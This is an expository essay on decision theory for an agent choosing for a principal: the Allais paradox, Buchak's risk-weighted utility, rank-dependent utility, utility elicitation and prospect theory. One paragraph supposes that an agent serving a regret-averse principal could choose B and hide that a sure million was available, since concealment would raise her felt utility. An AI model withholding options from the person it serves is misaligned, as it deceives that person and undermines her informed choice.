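Without a test for when outcomes count as different, every pattern of choice maximizes some expected utility. We can label each outcome with the lottery it came from, so that "$1 million from A" and "$1 million from B" are different outcomes. If the principal ranks the four lotteries A, B, D, C, from best to worst, we can assign utility 4 to every outcome of A, 3 to every outcome of B, 2 to every outcome of D and 1 to every outcome of C. The expected utilities are then 4, 3, 2 and 1, whatever the probabilities. The same method would work for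 a principal who preferred C to A, or who ranked the lotteries alphabetically.

Schwarz accepts this consequence and thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want a utility function over material goods that they can use to predict what people will buy. Philosophers want a general account of how a person's aims and beliefs bear on what she should do, whatever her aims are. That is a reasonable defence of the philosophers' project, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose for a principal. The agent learns nothing about the principal's next decision from the labelled utilities, because none of the outcomes will occur again.

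### Lotteries that nobody could offer

The vNM theorem assumes that the principal can rank every lottery over the outcomes on the list. After the redescription, one of these lotteries gives $1 million with probability 0.9 and "nothing, having passed up a sure million" with probability 0.1. If $d$ is greater than 9, this lottery has negative expected utility, so she should choose plain nothing over it.

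Nobody can offer her this choice. If the only alternative to the lottery is plain nothing, she isn't passing up a sure million by gambling. Adding a sure million to the options doesn't help, because she would then also be passing it up by taking nothing.

Savage's theory has the same problem, since it counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. The mother would need an opinion about an act whose outcome is "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" whether the coin lands heads or tails, but a toss that Ben wins either way isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) say in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Broome himself noted this tension.

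Even if people have preferences about impossible things, as a defender can reply, no choice could show whether the principal's preferences over these lotteries satisfy independence. The claim that she has a vNM utility would then rest partly on preferences the agent can never observe.

Bradley and Stefánsson instead use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't require all these combinations. Jeffrey assigns each proposition a desirability, which is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. In their account, someone with the Allais preferences finds it worse to gamble and win nothing if the other option would have guaranteed a prize.

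They apply the same analysis to an example similar to Machina's, in which a hospital has one kidney and two equally deserving patients, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. They think the theory must explain what makes an outcome fair, not just label it "fair". They say it is fair because the patient who died would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way.

This conflicts with Samuelson's well-known 1952 defence of independence. He argued that only one side of the coin can come up, so what would have happened on the other side should not "contaminate" the choice. The mother can reasonably reply that Ben's treat on tails is fair only because Abbie would have got it on heads.

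In Bradley and Stefánsson's framework, Allais choosers can satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms. But Bradley and Stefánsson also prove that such people do not maximize expected utility as the framework defines it, and they conclude that rationality doesn't require anyone to do so. Their approach keeps the idea of averaging over the ways things might turn out, but Allais choosers still have no vNM utility for sums of money.

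### In the outcome or in the weighing

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we can explain the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a person's attitude to risk to their utilities and probabilities, so that a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that expected utility can accommodate every preference that her theory allows.

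His method is easiest to see in B. Suppose a principal assigns utilities of 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million, and Buchak's theory gives these results weights of 0.0199, 0.9701 and 0.01 in B. These are the weights for someone who squares the chance of doing at least as well as each result. B is then worth 0.9701 + 0.02 = 0.9901, so she chooses A.

The weight on $5 million is a tenth of its probability. Pettigrew leaves the probability at 0.10 and instead divides the utility by ten, so $5 million won through B is worth 0.2. The same method makes $1 million won through B worth 1.09. The ordinary expected utility of B is then 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, as before.

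Buchak had predicted that any such scheme would either allow almost any utilities or contradict itself, but she concedes in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that this one does neither. A fixed rule ties the utility of a prize won through a gamble to the utility of the same prize received for sure, so what an agent learns from one lottery carries over to others.

She has another objection, which she illustrates with a different lottery. Adding 1 to every utility should change nothing of substance, but in B it changes the order of the outcomes:

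| | nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| utility if certain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| utility as a result of B | 0 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
| utility if certain, plus 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| utility as a result of B | 1.99 | 2.18 | 0.3 |

With the original zero, winning $5 million through B is better than winning nothing through B, but with the new zero it is worse, even though both versions represent the same preferences between lotteries. If there is a fact about how the principal ranks these outcomes, the redescribed utilities cannot reliably reflect it. Buchak calls these utilities a "muddle" of two separate attitudes.

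They also differ from what people say about regret. If plain nothing has utility 0, winning nothing in B carries no penalty, and only the top prize loses utility. Pettigrew's explanation, in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), is that a cautious person cares how sure she was of getting a prize, so she values a lucky win less than a gift of the same sum.

Buchak also objects that utilities should attach to a person's ends, and "$5 million won through B" mixes an end with the means to it. Pettigrew replies that people often care about both. Following Bernard Williams, he points out that someone may reasonably find a death she causes worse than the same death caused by somebody else. This example shows that such a preference is possible, but not that the Allais chooser has one. She would probably be surprised to hear that $5 million from B is worth less to her than $1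 million from B.

Buchak's account seems the more natural one for the Allais choices, at least for a principal who expects no regret. However, it cannot explain why the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, a lottery in Buchak's theory is never worth more than its best prize, however the results are weighted. To explain the mother's preference, we have to include fairness in the outcomes.

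### What the agent has to record

Suppose now that the principal really dreads having passed up a sure thing. Winning nothing is ordinarily worth 0 to her, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 1.2, but winning nothing after passing up a sure million is worth −1.5. She chooses A, which is worth 1, over B, which is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.015 = 0.995. She also chooses D.

An agent that describes outcomes only as sums of money will misjudge her preferences. To find the utility of $1 million, it runs a standard gamble with $5 million as the best outcome and nothing as the worst. Losing this gamble means having passed up a sure million, so she demands about a 93% (2.5/2.7) chance of winning. The agent concludes that the utility of $1 million is 93% of the way from that of nothing to that of $5 million. The right figure is 83% if the bottom of the scale is getting nothing without having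 passed up a sure million. The agent then predicts that she will choose C over D, since 0.11 × 0.93 is more than 0.10, and buys her C when she prefers D.

The agent went wrong because it learned a utility from menus that contained a sure million and used it on a menu that didn't, not because it miscalculated or observed the principal on an unusual day. To avoid this error, it must include in its description of each outcome what the principal could have had instead, and check on other menus whether "nothing" still means the same thing to her. The number of outcomes then grows with the number of menus. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), quoted by Schwarz, call models of regret along these lines "utterly unpractical" in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*.

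*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) considers the same option for AI assistants. In its example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. Nate takes a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the dull one. One could explain Kate's choice by saying that she values reliability more and including that in her utilities, but Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to model her attitude to risk separately.

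An agent that includes regret in the outcomes must also find out what the principal minds. If she minds only the feeling of regret, the agent could choose B for her and never mention that a sure million was available. B would then be worth 1.01 to her, so an agent maximizing her expected utility would have a reason to hide the other option. If she minds having lost a guaranteed prize, whether or not she ever finds out, hiding it doesn't help her and the agent should choose A.

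## Rank-dependent utility: a cardinal utility whose expectation is not maximized

If the principal has no special dread of passing up a sure million, the agent can go back to describing outcomes as sums of money and ask how she weighs their probabilities. In rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982, she has a utility for every outcome and a weighting function $w$ that turns probabilities into decision weights. The agent can measure both, and the utility is cardinal, but the principal does not maximize its expectation.

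### Why separate weights fail

Weighting probabilities in the obvious way, by replacing each $p_i$ in the expected-utility formula with $w(p_i)$, can lead the principal to reject a gamble that can't pay less than the alternative and may pay more. Suppose her utility is linear in money and $w(p) = p^2$. Then £100 for sure is worth 100, but a coin toss that pays £101 on heads and £100 on tails is worth only ¼ × 101 + ¼ × 100 = 50.25, so she would take the £100.

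This violates dominance (first-order stochastic dominance), the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. Almost nobody defends violating this principle.

A function that exaggerates small probabilities fails in the opposite direction. Wakker (2023), *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, gives the example of a lottery with 99 prizes between 1.00001 and 1.00099, each with a probability of 1%, and a 1% chance of nothing. Under the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, each 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, so the lottery's certainty equivalent is 6.9, more than six times its largest prize.

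No curved function avoids the problem. Splitting one event into two leaves the total weight unchanged only if $w(p+q) = w(p) + w(q)$, and if that holds for all probabilities, $w(p) = p$. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that people notice dominated options and discard them before evaluating the rest. Bernheim and Sprenger remark in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020) that most economists find this fix ad hoc and rarely use it.

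### Weighting the chance of doing at least as well

Quiggin's solution was to apply $w$ to the chance of getting at least a given outcome. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $P_j$ be the probability of getting $x_j$ or something better. The rank-dependent utility of the lottery is

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{n} w(P_j)\,\bigl[u(x_j) - u(x_{j-1})\bigr].$$

The principal is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each further increase in utility, from one outcome to the next better one, is multiplied by $w(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. The function $w$ rises from $w(0) = 0$ to $w(1) = 1$, and if $w(p) = p$ for every $p$, the formula reduces to expected utility.

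The coin toss for £100 or £101 is now worth 100 + ¼ × 1 = 100.25, slightly more than £100. Dominance holds in general because a dominating lottery has at least as high a probability of reaching each level, and an increasing $w$ preserves this ordering.

Collecting the terms for each outcome gives $x_j$ a decision weight of $w(P_j) - w(P_{j+1})$, where $P_{n+1} = 0$. These weights add to 1, but each depends on the outcome's rank as well as its probability. If the principal squares probabilities and a lottery has three equally likely outcomes, the worst has a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9.

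Now take the Allais lotteries, again with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, and $w(p) = p^2$:

| | expected utility | rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

She prefers A to B and D to C under rank-dependent utility, which is the Allais pattern. An agent that has measured her utilities correctly but maximizes their expectation will buy her B even though she prefers A.

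If $5 million has utility $v$, she prefers A to B when $v$ is below 2.99 and D to C when $v$ is above 1.21, so she has both preferences for any $v$ in between. They arise together because raising a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising a 10% chance to 11% adds only 0.0021.

Squaring does not produce the common ratio effect, however. Offered a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, the principal takes the sure sum if $u(3000)$ is more than 0.64 of $u(4000)$. Dividing both probabilities by four divides both weights by sixteen, so the threshold is still 0.64 and she cannot switch to the chance of 4,000. The switch requires $w(0.2)/w(0.25)$ to be larger than $w(0.8)/w(1)$. Tversky and Kahneman's estimated function, which is steep near 0 and near 1, gives a threshold of about 0.61 for the first pair and 0.90 for the scaled-down pair, so anyone whose ratio $u(3000)/u(4000)$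 lies between those values shows the effect.

### Buchak's third element

A psychologist can treat $w$ as a systematic mistake in handling probabilities. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same form, but she offers it as a theory of rational choice. It uses a risk function $r$ in place of $w$ and takes the person's own degrees of belief as the probabilities.

*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) illustrates the theory with two people who value money linearly and agree that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and Bob will pay only 10 cents, so Bob's $r(1/2)$ is 0.1. Bob would pay the same for a bet on tails, which shows that he considers heads and tails equally likely, even though his betting odds on heads alone would suggest that he gives it a 10% chance.

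Buchak argues that even when people like Alice and Bob know how likely each result is and how good it would be, they still have to decide how far a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. Expected utility theory permits only one answer, which is to weight each result by its probability. Buchak thinks reasonable people can answer differently, so she treats attitude to risk as a third element of rationality, alongside belief and desire.

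Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example that makes this attractive. In units of utility, one coin toss wins 10 or loses 1, while another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A third bet wins about 5.5 million with a probability of one in a million and otherwise loses 1. Each bet has an expected utility of 4.5. Someone who squares the probability of winning values them at 1.75, about −500,000 and about −1.

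A defender of expected utility can reply that if someone is not indifferent between these bets, the numbers are not her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This reply assumes that utility only summarizes choices. Buchak needs utility to mean more, and the measurement methods described below are her best evidence that it does.

Curved utilities also explain the refusal of small bets poorly, as Neth notes. The economist Matthew Rabin calculated in 2000 that an expected-utility maximizer who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. A rank-dependent agent with a linear utility and $r(1/2) = 1/4$, who considers each bet by itself, accepts an even bet whenever the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. She therefore refuses the $110 bet but accepts an even chance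 of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000.

The main objection comes from Savage's hundred tickets. With the squared weights, losing the million on ticket 1 lowers the gamble's value to the principal by 0.0199 if every other ticket pays a million, but by only 0.0021 if the other winning tickets are the ten from 2 to 11. By Savage's reasoning, the other tickets should make no difference. Buchak answers that the principal chooses a whole gamble before the draw, and may reasonably care about features of the whole, such as its worst result. This makes the attitude understandable, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that the value of a gamble can only come from what each ticket would give her.

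Critics also object that $r$ can be almost any increasing function, including one that makes a person care almost only about the worst case. But expected utility theory places just as few limits on utilities, and a sufficiently curved utility can also produce extreme caution. A more serious worry is that people with such weights may run into problems when they make decisions in stages.

### The axiom that replaces independence

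Rank-dependent utility keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and weakens the sure-thing principle. Fennema and Wakker (1996), in *A Test of Rank-Dependent Utility in the Context of Ambiguity*, explain the change with gambles like these, in Dutch guilders:

| | event 1 | event 2 | event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 3 | 5 | shared prize |
| risky | 2 | 7 | shared prize |

Under the full sure-thing principle, the size of the shared prize makes no difference. Suppose that the three events are equally likely, utility is linear and the principal squares probabilities. If the shared prize is 12, event 1 is the worst (weight 5/9) and event 2 is in the middle (weight 3/9). The risky gamble gains 2 on event 2 and loses 1 on event 1, so it is better by 2 × 3/9 − 5/9 = 1/9. Reducing the shared prize to 8 doesn't change the order of the events, so the weights stay the same. But if the shared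 prize is 4, event 2 becomes the best and its weight falls to 1/9. The safe gamble is then better by 5/9 − 2/9 = 3/9.

Two gambles are comonotonic if no event pays more than another under one gamble and less under the other. The weaker axiom, called comonotonic independence, requires the principal to ignore the shared prize only when all four gambles are comonotonic. It therefore rules out a switch when the prize changes from 12 to 8, but allows one when it changes from 8 to 4.

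The restriction allows the Allais choices. Ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12–100 in B but more in C, so B and C are not comonotonic and the axiom does not apply.

Comonotonic independence fixes the weights while the ranks stay the same, but it does not give the principal a single utility function. For that, theorists add a condition about differences, called comonotonic trade-off consistency. If raising one prize from £100 to £169 makes up for the same loss elsewhere as raising it from £169 to £256, the two increases must be equally valuable in every other comparison between comonotonic gambles.

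Buchak proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all her conditions, only one probability function and one risk function represent them in her theory, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Similarly, when the probabilities are known, as in the Allais lotteries, $w$ is unique and $u$ is cardinal.

### Measuring the utility without knowing the weights

An agent who uses the standard gamble gets the wrong utilities if the principal weights probabilities. If the principal squares them, Bangkok's utility in the holiday example is $w(3/4) = 9/16$, not the $3/4$ that the agent calculated.

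Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a method in which the weights cancel out. The agent tosses a fair coin and offers the principal two gambles. One pays £100 on heads and £16 on tails. The other pays only £9 on tails, but more on heads, and the agent raises its heads prize until she finds the two gambles equally good. Say she settles on £169. The agent then puts £169 in place of £100 and repeats the question, and so on:

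| heads or tails | equally good |
|---|---|
| £100 or £16 | £169 or £9 |
| £169 or £16 | £256 or £9 |
| £256 or £16 | £361 or £9 |

Heads is always the better side, so its weight is always $w(1/2)$, which we can shorten to $W$. The first row means that

$$W u(100) + (1-W)\,u(16) = W u(169) + (1-W)\,u(9),$$

and therefore

$$u(169) - u(100) = \frac{1-W}{W}\,\bigl[u(16) - u(9)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side contains no heads prizes, so it is the same for every row. The steps from £100 to £169, £169 to £256 and £256 to £361 must therefore be equal in utility, whatever $W$ is. If the agent sets the utility of £100 at 0 and that of £361 at 1, then £169 has a utility of ⅓ and £256 has a utility of ⅔.

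These are the answers of someone whose utility for money is its square root and who squares probabilities, but the agent did not need to know either fact. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utility would answer £121, £144 and £169, which are shorter steps along the same curve. If the agent had used a standard gamble between £100 and £361, the first person would have asked for an 82% chance of the larger sum before giving up a sure £256. The agent would so have put the utility of £256 at 0.82 instead of ⅔.

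Once the agent knows her utility function, it can measure the weights, as Neth describes. It asks what sure sum is as good as a coin toss between £361 and £100. She answers about £150, which lies a quarter of the way up the utility scale, so $w(1/2)$ is ¼. Repeating this with other probabilities gives the whole function.

*Wakker & Deneffe (1996) Tradeoff Method Help* acknowledges that the method needs more questions and more complicated lotteries than the standard gamble, and that errors can accumulate because each answer goes into the next question. If the principal says £180 in the first round when she means £169, all the later steps start from the wrong amount.

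Wakker and Deneffe found that people were more averse to risk over years of life than over money. The trade-off method gave utilities with similar curvature for both, so the extra risk aversion apparently came from larger departures from expected utility. An agent that used standard gambles would have wrongly attributed it to how much people value additional years.

### What kind of utility this is

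If a principal satisfies the axioms of rank-dependent utility, the theory's formula ranks lotteries as she does. Unless $w$ is linear, she has no utility whose expectation gives the same ranking. It is less clear whether she has a cardinal utility in some other sense, because the formula contains one but its meaning depends on accepting the theory.

Suppose an agent asks only about lotteries that pay a prize $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If $u(0) = 0$, the value of such a lottery is $w(p)\,u(x)$. Wakker notes that raising both factors to the same power leaves the ranking unchanged. A principal who squares probabilities and has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 therefore gives the same answers as an expected-utility maximizer with utilities of 0, 1 and √2. The two differ on lotteries with more than one prize. The expected-utility maximizer values B at 0.89 + 0.10 × √2, or about 1.03,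 and chooses it over A.

Asking about every possible lottery tells these two theories apart, but it does not single out one utility. On a scale from 0 to 1, the principal's rank-dependent utility $u$ for $1 million is 0.5. Let $v$ be the square root of $u$, so that $1 million has a $v$ of about 0.71. Replacing $u$ with $v^2$ in the formula leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged. A standard gamble gives $v$, so $v$ also has some claim to be her utility. Pettigrew's redescribed outcomes fit the same choices with yet another set of utilities.

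The uniqueness theorem does not contradict this, because it covers only utilities used in the rank-dependent form. The utility $u$ is preferable because equal differences in $u$, unlike those in $v$, offset the same losses across trade-offs. That is decent evidence that $u$ measures something about the principal. Better evidence would come from outside the theory, for example if she also judged, with no gambles involved, that going from £100 to £169 was as big an improvement as going from £169 to £256.

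The agent doesn't have to settle this to choose for her. It can maximize the whole rank-dependent value, which ranks lotteries the same way under either description. To do so, it needs one utility for each outcome and one weighting function, which is not much more than it needs under expected utility. If it maximized the expectation of $u$ instead, it would be overruling her attitude to risk and would need a justification other than her preferences.

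The agent can no longer consider parts of a decision separately. In the guilder example, whether the risky gamble is worth taking depends on the prize for event 3, even though that prize is the same under both options. Bernheim and Sprenger mention a practical case from work on insurance by Levon Barseghyan and colleagues. Whether a household considers its home and car insurance together or separately affects how outcomes rank, and therefore how much weight each one receives. An agent buying insurance for the principal would have to know which risks she considers together.

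### Do people's weights depend on rank?

Some direct tests have not supported the theory's central assumption, that an event's weight depends on how its prize ranks among the others. If the assumption holds, changing a prize that both gambles share should affect choices more often when it alters the order of the events. Fennema and Wakker tested this by having 60 students choose between gambles on irregular dice, for prizes of up to 15 guilders (about $9). They found that rank-dependent utility described the choices no better than expected utility did.

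Bernheim and Sprenger measured the weights directly. In their main experiment, a lottery paid $24 with probability 0.3, $18 with some other probability, and a third prize, X, otherwise. They raised the $24 prize by $5 and found the reduction in the $18 prize that left each person indifferent. This reduction depends on the weights of the two prizes. When X rises from just below $24 to well above it, the $24 prize drops from best to middle, so under rank-dependent utility its weight, and therefore the reduction, should change suddenly. Standard estimates of the weighting function imply that the reduction should shrink by 22% to 46%, but the actual changes were between −3% and +3%.

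Linear probability weighting, as in expected utility, does not seem to explain this result. When Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the implied weighting function was clearly curved, with an average slope about 19% lower between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. So people seemed to weight probabilities without regard to rank, which should make them violate dominance as separate weights predict.

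In a third experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split one prize into two slightly different ones, each with half the probability. This should make the lottery more attractive if people weight each probability separately, and should have almost no effect if their weights depend on rank. People valued the lottery noticeably less after the split. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes because such lotteries are harder to understand.

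Wakker objects that the experiment recorded rules of thumb instead of preferences. The lotteries were complicated, but the differences between them were only about $5, too little to make people think carefully. X was also the same in both lotteries, so people could ignore it. He cites his 2007 study with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used larger differences and clearer displays and mostly found that weights did depend on rank.

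Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test with training, visual displays, fewer questions and prizes up to sixteen times as large. In some tasks, X also differed slightly between the lotteries so that nobody could cancel it. On average, the required reduction still changed by at most about 3% when the ranks changed.

Wakker replies that they mostly raised the prizes without raising the differences between them. Only one condition with real payments had a larger difference, of $20, and he thinks it may show rank dependence. But the reduction in that condition grew by about 15%, roughly twice the standard error of the change, when X became the best prize. The standard weighting function, which gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes, implies that the reduction should shrink. The reduction would grow for somebody who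 squares probabilities, but by far more than 15%. With so many comparisons, one result of this size could also be chance, so the condition gives little support to the usual version of the theory.

The positive proposals are no stronger. Separate weights still lead to absurd values for lotteries with many prizes, and people may not generally dislike lotteries with many outcomes. Wakker counts three papers in which splitting a prize mostly made lotteries less attractive, nine in which it mostly made them more attractive, and five with no clear direction. He doesn't claim that rank-dependent weighting is accurate, and his bibliography lists 59 violations of prospect theory, whose 1992 version uses it. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker 2024), he accepts that the curvature Bernheim and Sprenger found, combined with the lack of rank effects, violates the theory. He considers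 this an old result about splitting events, and defends rank dependence mainly because nobody has found a workable replacement.

An agent should therefore not assume that its principal's weights depend on rank just because she chooses A and D. This dispute affects the trade-off method less, since its gambles have only two outcomes whose order never changes, and separate weights would cancel in the same way. The agent could measure her utility for money reasonably well and still misjudge how she values B, which has three outcomes. Before relying on the formula for such lotteries, it should ask her three-outcome questions, with differences large enough to matter to her, to see whether her answers change when the ranks do.

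## Prospect theory: utility measured from a reference point

Rank-dependent utility changes how the principal weighs probabilities, but each outcome still has one utility, regardless of how she reached it. Prospect theory drops this restriction too, and assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and that losses count for more than gains of the same size.

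Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students about many gambles. One was a coin toss that loses $20 or wins $50. The students said how much a second toss, which could lose $50, would have to win to be just as good. The median answer was $112, so an extra $30 of losses required an extra $62 of winnings. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every amount, so that neither toss could lose money, an extra $29 was enough. The likelier explanation is that the $30 was no longer a loss, since having $70 more in the bank could hardly change the answer so much.

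### Value and weights

Let $x$ be the change from the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's value function is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

They estimated the parameters separately for each student. The median $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.88, and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

Exponents below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity to both gains and losses. Winning $100 is worth 57.5, but winning a second $100 adds only 48.4. The second $100 lost also hurts less than the first, which gives people a reason to gamble rather than accept a sure loss.

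The parameter $\lambda$ represents loss aversion. It makes losing $100 worth −129.5, so a coin toss for $100 either way is a bad bet. The students wanted to win at least $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. The median parameters predict about $274, so they summarize people's choices only roughly.

The theory also has one weighting function for gains, $w^+$, and another for losses, $w^-$. Both have the form

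$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\bigl(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\bigr)^{1/c}},$$

with a median $c$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13 if it is a chance of winning and 0.11 if it is a chance of losing. A 95% chance gets 0.79 or 0.85. If a lottery has one gain $x$ with probability $p$ and one loss $-y$ with probability $q$, its value is

$$w^+(p)\,v(x) + w^-(q)\,v(-y).$$

When there are several gains, the weights accumulate from the best gain downwards, as in rank-dependent utility, and when there are several losses, from the worst loss upwards.

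A single rank-dependent function could not describe how people weight both gains and losses. With one function, someone who gives a 50% chance of winning a weight of 0.42 would have to give a 50% chance of losing a weight of 0.58, but all 25 students gave both chances a weight below one half.

Tversky and Kahneman offer their theory as a description of how people choose. Unlike Buchak, they do not claim that choosing this way is rational.

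### The fourfold pattern

Together, the two functions produce four different attitudes to risk. Take a 5% chance of winning $100. Its value is 0.132 × 57.5 = 7.6, which is also the value of a sure $10, so a person with the median parameters would rather have the gamble than its average value of $5. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, and the last column shows the students' median answers:

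| | average value | equivalent sure sum in theory | students' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Loss aversion doesn't affect this pattern, because no row mixes gains with losses, so $\lambda$ cancels. The doubts about rank dependence don't affect it either, because each lottery has only one outcome other than zero.

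Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. They received a flat fee and never played the gambles. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income. Even at those stakes, the Beijing students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times the gamble's expected value. But they showed little risk aversion when winning was likely, perhaps because Kachelmeier and Shehata asked for selling prices, which tend to be high.

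An agent can't summarize its principal's attitudes to risk with a single measure of caution. The students' caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution about unlikely losses, with an average correlation of about 0.05.

### Paying 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1

Suppose the principal can pay £3 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £100. The expected loss is £1, so an agent that minimizes her expected costs would decline. But prospect theory gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.04. If value is linear in money, going uninsured is as bad for her as losing £4 for sure, so she buys the policy. With the median exponent of 0.88, she would pay at most about £2.55, which is less than the £3 price but far more than the expected loss.

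A sharply curved utility for wealth could also explain the purchase. To test the two explanations, Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they were undecided about insuring some property at the regular price. The students could instead choose an unusual policy that required only half the premium up front. If damage occurred, there was a 50% chance that they would pay the other half and the company would cover the whole loss, and a 50% chance that they would get their payment back and bear the loss themselves. Anyone with a concave utility for wealth who is undecided about the regular policy should accept this one, but 80% refused it.

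Prospect theory can explain the refusal. With linear value, the principal is undecided about regular insurance when it costs £3.97. Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces its weight only from 0.040 to 0.025, so the remaining risk is still as bad as losing £2.50 for sure. With the premium added, the half-price policy is as bad as losing about £4.47, so she would rather pay £3.97 to remove the risk entirely.

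### Turning gains into losses

In the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky took several choices between gains and turned every gain into a loss of the same size. The table shows how many people chose the first option in each pair (95 people answered the first two rows and 66 the others):

| | as gains | as losses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000, or 3,000 for sure | 20% | 92% |
| 20% chance of 4,000, or 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 42% |
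| 45% chance of 6,000, or 90% chance of 3,000 | 14% | 92% |
| 0.1% chance of 6,000, or 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 73% | 30% |

The majority switched sides in every row, although the 42% in the second row could differ from 50% by chance. Kahneman and Tversky called this the reflection effect. It rules out the explanation that people take the sure 3,000 because they dislike variability. A sure loss of 3,000 doesn't vary, and it is smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3,200, yet 92% chose the gamble.

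Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 1979 choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries, using imaginary sums adjusted to local incomes. They replicated the results for 94% of the choices and for 12 of 13 comparisons between choices, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. Reflection was the least reliable effect, appearing in 73% of their tests across countries, whereas the other effects appeared in every country. The second row of the table was the comparison that failed to replicate, because people divided almost equally over both the gains and the losses.

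This is strong evidence that the 1979 answers were not peculiar to a few classrooms. It is less informative about loss aversion, because none of the 17 choices involved a gamble that could bring either a gain or a loss.

### What happens to the principal's utility

As long as the reference point stays fixed, the principal's utility is cardinal in a stronger sense than a vNM utility. The zero of a vNM utility is arbitrary, but in prospect theory the reference point must have a value of zero. For example, the decision weights on the two outcomes of a coin toss that wins or loses £100 are 0.42 and 0.45, which add up to only about 0.87. Adding 1 to every value would therefore raise the value of the toss by about 0.87 and the value of any sure sum by 1, which could change her ranking. Only the unit is arbitrary, as with length, so it makes sense to say that winning £200 is worth 1.84 times as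 much to her as winning £100.

Moving the reference point causes a more serious problem. In one pair of questions, Ruggeri and colleagues asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. They also asked people to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both questions, the sure option leaves a person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves her with either 1,000 or 2,000. In all 19 countries, people were more willing to gamble when the question mentioned losses.

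A principal who takes the sure gain in the first question and gambles in the second has no utility over final wealth, with or without probability weights, because she prefers the sure 1,500 in one question and the gamble in the other. The Allais choices still allowed a function that ranks lotteries, which an agent could maximize. Here the agent can't rank the two lotteries until somebody specifies the reference point.

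One could treat "1,500, counted as a gain" and "1,500, counted as a loss" as different outcomes, each with its own value, as philosophers did with winning nothing after turning down a sure million. But the agent would still need to know which description applied, and the only difference might be how somebody had phrased the question.

### Choosing the words, choosing the preference

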